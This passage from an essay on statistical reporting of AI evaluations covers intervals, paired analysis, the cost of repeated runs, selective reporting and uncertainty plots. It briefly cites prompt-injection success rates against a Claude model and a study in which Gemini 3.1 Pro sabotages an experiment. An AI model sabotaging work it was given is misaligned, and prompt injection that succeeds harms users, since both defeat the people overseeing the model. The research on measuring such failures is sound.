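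Ortin applied the standard to two models on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Each run was one pass through the whole test. Ortin set the temperature high, at 2.0, to make the variation easy to see.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the whole test | 30 | 67 |
| Mean success rate | 93.4% | 82.4% |
| Standard deviation over runs (points) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 95% interval | 92.9–93.8% | 81.9–82.9% |

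Ortin makes clear that these intervals describe the two models on these 164 problems. An interval for similar problems in general can be estimated from the table. If Gemini's responses to different problems are independent, its within-item variance is 164 × 0.011², or about 0.020. The total variance of a single score is 0.934 × 0.066, or 0.062, which leaves 0.042 between items. With 30 runs, the standard error is √((0.042 + 0.020 / 30) / 164), or 1.6 points, and the interval runs from about 90% to 97%. This is nearly eight times as wide as the published interval, and further runs would hardly narrow it. A safety tester who followed Ortin's example and wrote that a model "rarely helps with weapons" would be using the wrong interval, because the claim extends beyond the requests tested.

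The comparison between the two models has a similar weakness. Ortin recommends a paired analysis when two systems attempt the same problems, but in the example compares the two lists of total scores as independent samples. The difference was 11.0 points, with a 95% interval from 10.3 to 11.6. The difference between the models' success rates on each problem would have shown how consistent Gemini's advantage was across problems.

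The example also reports Cliff's δ, an effect size equal to the chance that a random run of one model beats a random run of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. It was 1.0 because every Gemini run beat every Qwen run. But with the same standard deviations, a true gap of only 6 points would have given about 0.99. Total scores vary less from run to run on a longer test, so δ moves towards 1 for any real difference, however small. For a safety intervention, the change in percentage points with its interval is easier to interpret.

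### What accompanies published scores

Published results seldom meet even the simplest of these requests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that gathers AI test results and flags missing information, but gives no grades. The team chose what to look for by reviewing 52 papers and interviewing people who produce or use evaluations. The tool draws about 102,000 results, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from the repository that Batzner and colleagues set up.

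| Gap | Share |
|---|---|
| Results without at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Results without the temperature | 93.9% |
| Results without the limit on response length | 95.6% |
| Agent results without a test plan or limits | 100% |
| Model and benchmark pairs with results from only one party | 98.2% |

The basic settings are the temperature and the length limit, plus three more for agents. They don't include the seed, so even a result reported with all of them may be impossible to reproduce exactly. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside party, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

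These figures describe entries in a repository, many of which came from leaderboards and automatic converters. A temperature that a developer gave in a footnote counts as missing if nobody copied it into the repository. This limitation matters even more for the finding that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the source that supplies many of those fields, so the median benchmark probably lacks one, and the 10.7% partly measures that source's coverage.

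Reuel and colleagues also compared scores from different organisations. Among 181 groups of results for the same model, benchmark and metric, 94 (52%) had a gap of more than 5%. Their check ignores sampling error, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. In Miller's example, where success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two testers who each ran the same 100 questions once with identical settings would differ by at least 5 points about 44% of the time. Flagging only gaps that are large relative to the standard error of the difference would separate chance gaps from real disagreements.

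Among benchmarks in a public repository, 0.8% of the results for safety benchmarks came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. The low safety figure is encouraging, but it leaves out the many safety results in system cards that come from private tests no outsider can run.

Academic papers often lack statistical analysis too. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which included any statistical test. Arawjo also notes that AI scores often appear without error bars. Google DeepMind did give standard errors for a mathematics system, and Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data.

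Arawjo suggests a chart whose bar is solid across the 95% interval and fades through the 99% and 99.9% intervals, so readers are less likely to treat the bar's end as a sharp boundary. For a test with no unsafe responses in 50 independent runs, a bar based on Wilson intervals would be solid up to 7%, faint at 12% and almost invisible at 18%.

### What developers report about safety

Developers report safety results in widely varying detail, even between tests from the same company. A reader can't calculate a suitable error bar from Anthropic's average refusal rate for 61 malicious coding requests. The 95% interval would be about 2.3 points either way if every request had the same chance of getting past Claude Mythos 5.1, but 7.4 points if the model always refused some requests and never refused the others. Anthropic could resolve this with one line stating how many requests the model refused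 ten times, nine times and so on.

Anthropic's prompt injection results are more informative because they count scenarios as well as attempts. At least one attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 27 of 40 coding scenarios. If the scenarios are unrelated, this gives a Wilson interval of 52–80% for the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts would succeed. The success rate per attempt is harder to interpret because the 8,000 attempts come from only 40 scenarios and the results for each scenario are missing.

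Anthropic breaks down its results on harmful requests by policy area, which shows where Claude Fable 5.1 did worse than an earlier model, but not how many individual requests it handled better or worse. The width of the error bar on the overall rate depends on whether translations of one request count as separate items.

OpenAI warns that error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, which is a good example of what the NIST draft calls a qualified claim. OpenAI also defines success in the jailbreak test, so readers can see how it combines the attempts on each item into one score.

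Lynch and colleagues released the most complete data, publishing every transcript from their sabotage scenario. But all the runs for a model share that one scenario, so they form a single cluster. Readers can use them to estimate how often Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotages that experiment, but not how often it would sabotage others.

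## Which of these practices are worth their cost?

Cost may explain why published results leave so much out, but it justifies only some of the omissions. Testers can produce clustered standard errors, paired differences, flip rates and plots from results they already have. Repeated runs, extra templates and new scenarios require new responses, and extra training seeds require training new models. A second judge can score stored responses.

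Singh wrote up one of the comparisons between the compression methods GPTQ and AWQ in two versions, which shows how much reanalysis can add without a new experiment. The conventional version gives only the two accuracies, which differ by 0.58 points. The fuller version adds an interval for the gap (−2.24 to +1.34 points), the flip rate, and the number of items needed to test for equivalence within 2 points (about 2,730, compared with the 1,000 used).

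The table below assumes that the team already saves one row per run. Costs marked with an asterisk come from sources. Singh's example supports the zero cost for paired differences, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* supports the zero cost for release. The judging prices come from *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), which puts a human judgment at $5 and a model judgment at one cent or less. Costs given as multiples of the original test come from simple arithmetic, and the remaining costs are rough estimates.

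| Practice | Extra compute or fees | Page space | Staff effort | What it can reveal | When it adds little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard errors | None | One number per score | An hour | How little related items add | The items are unrelated, or the claim covers only these items |
| Paired differences, flip rate | None* | One line | An hour | Gains and losses that cancel | The two conditions used different items |
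| Per-item plot | None | A third of a page | Half a day | Reversals and groups of items | One run per item and no groups to plot |
| Quantile summary | None if repeated runs exist | Two columns | Two hours | Failures concentrated in a few items | Very few runs per item |
| Release of per-item outputs | None* | A link | One to five days, more for hazardous text | Errors the team missed | The file lacks identifiers |
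| Second model judge | Up to $0.01 per response* | One column | Half a day | A judge that is too strict, or stricter under one condition | A program can check the outcome exactly |
| Human check of 50 responses | $250* | One sentence | A day | Whether the verdicts are right | The sample has hardly any unsafe or disputed responses |
| Repeated runs | One more test per run | One column | Two hours | Erratic behaviour | The team only wants a more precise average |
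| More templates | One more test per template | A small table | A day | Results that depend on wording | The product uses one fixed template |
| New scenarios | One run per new prompt | None | An hour per scenario | Failures in untested situations | The claim covers a fixed list |
| Training seeds | One training run and one test per seed | One row per seed | Two days | Whether the result was luck | The claim covers one released model |

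### A budget for 200 prompts

Running each of the invented team's 200 prompts once before and once after training takes 400 responses. Running each prompt ten times in each of five templates, before and after training, for each of three training seeds takes 200 × 2 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 60,000. If the three trained models start from the same original, the team can test the original once instead of once per seed, which reduces the total to 40,000. Running each prompt once in each template before and after training, as the team did in its earlier comparison of five templates, takes 200 × 2 × 5 = 2,000.

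Generating a short chatbot response and having a model judge it costs about one cent. Running agents costs far more. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each.

| Design | Responses | Chatbot | Agent | Standard error of the change (points) |
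|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, one template, one trained model | 400 | $4 | $740 | 5.3 |
| Five templates once each, one trained model | 2,000 | $20 | $3,700 | 5.0 |
| Five templates once each, three trained models | 4,000 | $40 | $7,400 | 4.3 |
| Fully crossed | 60,000 | $600 | $110,000 | 4.2 |

The prices exclude training. The last column gives the standard error of the six-point fall as an estimate of the training method's effect in new scenarios. It is calculated from the variances in the earlier examples, including a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs, and differences between templates are treated as random. The fully crossed design costs 15 times as much as the design above it and lowers the standard error by 0.1 points.

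Messing projected a similar pattern for judging 141 stored responses from a safety benchmark. Using three judges with three prompt wordings each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of judging each response once. Using the same three judges with five wordings and eight repetitions of each would raise the cost to 120 times that baseline and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

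Because every prompt appears once in every template, the 2,000-response design can separate the average effect of a template from that of a prompt. It can also show whether training helps under each template. But with only one response per combination, it can't distinguish a chance failure from a template that reliably causes failure on one particular prompt. It also can't distinguish the effect of the training method from chance variation in one training run, or a change in the model from a quirk of the judge.

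Running a random quarter of the combinations a second time would fill the first of these gaps and require 500 more responses. If the two runs disagree on 10% of those combinations, the within-item variance is about 0.05, and any variation beyond that between templates on the same prompt reflects a real difference between the templates.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, apply the same idea to recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They estimate the average over five planned runs of each of 880 tasks from only 1,100 results: one per task, plus a second for a random quarter of the tasks. They use disagreements between the paired results to limit how far the unseen runs could move the score. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 results drawn at random, with a median reduction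 of 30.6%. The intervals cover only the planned runs of those 880 tasks, so they don't support claims about new tasks.

Another way to save money is to start with a pilot and then give extra runs to the questions whose results vary most, as *Position* (2025) proposes. This method can miss rare harms. A prompt that produces an unsafe response 10% of the time has a 59% chance of producing none in five pilot runs, and the method would then give it no further runs.

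### More runs or more scenarios?

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which left little chance variation to average out. They used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, so the gain could be larger at higher temperatures.

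They also derive the number of runs per item that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

R* = √((within-item variance / between-item variance) × (cost of a new item / cost of one run))

For the invented team, each item is a scenario, and one run of its five wordings under both conditions takes ten responses. Chance contributes about 0.020 to the variance of the change in a scenario's average, and everything that more runs can't remove contributes about 0.058, a ratio of 0.34. Suppose a new scenario takes an hour to write and check, at $60. For a chatbot, ten responses cost $0.10, and the formula gives about 14 runs per scenario. For an agent, ten responses cost $18.40, so the formula gives one run.

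| Change to the 400-response test | Standard error, one trained model (points) | Extra cost, chatbot | Extra cost, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | – | – |
| Run every prompt twice | 4.1 | $4 | $740 |
| Run every prompt ten times | 3.9 | $36 | $6,600 |
| Add 40 scenarios, one run each | 3.1 | $2,400 | $3,100 |

For an agent, 40 new scenarios cost less than half as much as ten runs and improve precision far more. For a chatbot, ten runs are well worth their cost, but additional runs can't bring the standard error below 3.8 points. A team that needs a smaller standard error has to write more scenarios, whatever its responses cost.

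The best reason to repeat a test is often to learn how much a model's results vary between runs, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem for this. A claim about one particular task requires repeated runs of that task, because adding new tasks can't make it more precise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested coding agents repeatedly on the same task and found that detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, while telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113.

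### The same experiment at three lengths

A paper with room for one sentence could report the invented experiment like this:

> Training lowered the unsafe rate on 200 prompts (40 scenarios, each in five wordings) from 20% to 14%, a change of −6 points (95% interval −14.7 to +2.7, clustered by scenario); 26 prompts became safe and 14 became unsafe.

A reader can conclude that the evidence for improvement is weak and that some prompts probably got worse, but the sentence doesn't show which ones, or how many would have changed without training.

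With half a page, the team can add a small table and one figure.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, main judge | 20% | 14% | −6 points (−14.7 to +2.7) |
| Unsafe, second judge | 13% | 9% | −4 points |
| Verdicts changed after training | | | 26 to safe, 14 to unsafe |
| Verdicts changed in a plain rerun of the trained model | | | 10 to safe, 10 to unsafe |

The figure shows the number of scenarios at each combination of unsafe wordings before and after training.

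```
Unsafe wordings
after training

   5  |   .    .    .    .    .    1
   4  |   1    .    .    .    .    1
   3  |   2    .    .    .    1    .
   2  |   .    .    .    1    .    .
   1  |   1    .    .    2    1    .
   0  |  22    2    4    1    .    .
      +------------------------------
          0    1    2    3    4    5
        Unsafe wordings before training
```

Thirteen scenarios improved, 23 had the same count and four got worse. Those four had no unsafe wordings before training and account for 11 of the 14 new failures afterwards. A developer would know to rerun those four first. The table also shows that the unsafe count fell under both judges, and that about half as many verdicts change without any training.

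The longest version adds an appendix with the results for all five templates under both judges, the exact instructions and settings, and a data file. The file has 2,200 rows, 2,000 from the five templates and 200 from the rerun, each with both judges' verdicts. A reader can use it to find that the main judge's verdicts show no improvement under the template that asks the model to reason first, read the responses on which the judges disagree, and recalculate the interval with other clusters. A reader still can't tell from the file what a second training run would have produced.

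### More displays, more room to choose

With five templates and two judges, the team has ten versions of its main result, ranging from an 8-point fall to a 1-point rise. It could report only the best-looking one. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability*, a review of several disciplines, warns that choosing the "nicest" of many analyses can greatly exaggerate a result, especially in small samples.

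Authors' choices matter even when the authors are honest. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, research teams produced 1,253 statistical models, no two alike, and teams with more expertise varied just as much.

In Messing's formula, the exaggeration equals the standard deviation of the noise between versions times the expected maximum of as many draws from a standard bell curve as there are versions. If ten versions of a result differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will look about 3 points better than the average. Messing also applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by people's votes on pairs of responses. If one judge with one prompt replaced the voters, a developer who submitted 27 variants of a model and published only the best could expect to gain 56 rating points. Averaging over three judges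 and five prompts would reduce the gain to 32.

The usual remedy is to name one primary result before the test. The invented team could write down, in perhaps half an hour, that its primary result is the change in the unsafe rate under template 1, scored by the main judge, with a 95% interval clustered by scenario. The team can then report everything else as secondary, including the template for which the main judge's scores showed no improvement. A fixed rule for the figure, such as plotting every scenario, also prevents the team from choosing which scenarios to show.

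Selective display is also a problem in reports with only one number, because the team chose a template and a judge, and readers can't see the alternatives. Naming a primary result doesn't stop a team from picking easy scenarios or running the test twice without reporting it.

### Do readers understand the plots?

Error bars are familiar but easy to misread. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) reviews the known mistakes. Some readers think every value inside the bar is equally likely, others ignore the bar altogether, and even experts confuse standard errors with confidence intervals. Leaving out the uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because readers then have to imagine it.

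Correctly drawn error bars can also make an effect look bigger than it is. In *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), participants saw either a confidence interval for the average or a prediction interval, which shows how much individual outcomes vary. Those who saw the confidence interval overestimated how well the treatment worked and were willing to pay more for it. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found the same tendency among medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty in three randomised experiments. Showing both kinds of uncertainty gave readers a more accurate picture.

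This is probably the best evidence for showing item-level results beside an average. A reader could take an error bar around "−6 points" to mean that training made most prompts slightly safer, when 160 of the 200 verdicts stayed the same. Reporting how many verdicts changed in each direction, 26 and 14, prevents that misreading in one line, without a plot.

The evidence on dense plots is mixed. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026), people identified the shape of a distribution more accurately from 22 individual forecasts than from confidence intervals, most clearly when the shape was flat rather than a bell curve. Showing 22 forecasts instead of nine had no consistent benefit. *Croissant Charts* (2026) tested 808 people and found that quantile dot plots, in which each dot stands for an equal share of the distribution, were the worst of the charts tested for comparing the widths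 of two similar distributions.

The best display also depends on the task. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain list of a model's responses with a graph that merges their shared wording. In three studies with 40 to 47 participants each, the graph was better for judging which set of responses was more varied, and the list was better for finding specific differences. A safety report could likewise plot the spread and print a few responses in full.

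None of these experiments used safety results. They give a team little reason to leave out its figure, but they do suggest testing it on a colleague who hasn't seen the data.

### Who can afford more runs?

The leaderboard's $40,000 paid for one round of testing, and Hugging Face estimates that eight rounds would cost about $320,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a software benchmark on which one pass costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Outside safety testers are short of time as well as money. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and researchers often share one connection with a usage cap. At ten requests a minute, 2,000 responses would take a little over three hours and 60,000 more than four days.

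If journals or regulators demanded ten runs and three training seeds from everyone, they would favour large developers and might silence the outsiders who check them. But a small team can do all the reanalysis in the cost table and some new runs, at least with small open models. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran their whole five-template audit on a single graphics processor.

A fairer rule would require more expensive evidence for stronger claims. A small team with one run per prompt can report clustered, paired results and state that they come from one template and one judge. A developer that calls its model safe enough to release should pay for repeated runs, and often only the developer can retrain the model. Developers could also raise the caps for outside testers. Sharing outputs would help too. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods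 for shortening benchmarks combined.

### Precise answers to the wrong question

A narrow error bar can make a bad test look scientific. Messing points out that a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech gives precise but incomplete results. More data can even make the interval less trustworthy. When Messing scored Chatbot Arena comparisons with one judge and one prompt, nominal 95% intervals captured the average over all judges and prompts reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra data had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and prompt.

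Faulty scoring has the same effect. In one of Singh's checks, changing the rule for finding the answer in a model's text raised the model's score on the school maths test GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the text was the same. A tester could have calculated a correct standard error for either score.

Stating the scope next to the number, as in "20% of these prompts, according to this judge", is better than removing the error bar. A bare "20% unsafe" has the same faults and looks more certain. Item-level records also reveal some faults, such as the bAbI questions that partly measured which animal a model tends to name. But no reanalysis can reveal a failure in a scenario that nobody wrote. If the invented team tested only single requests, and real users get harmful help through long conversations, even 60,000 responses would miss the problem. The team should write some long conversations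 before it pays for a second run.
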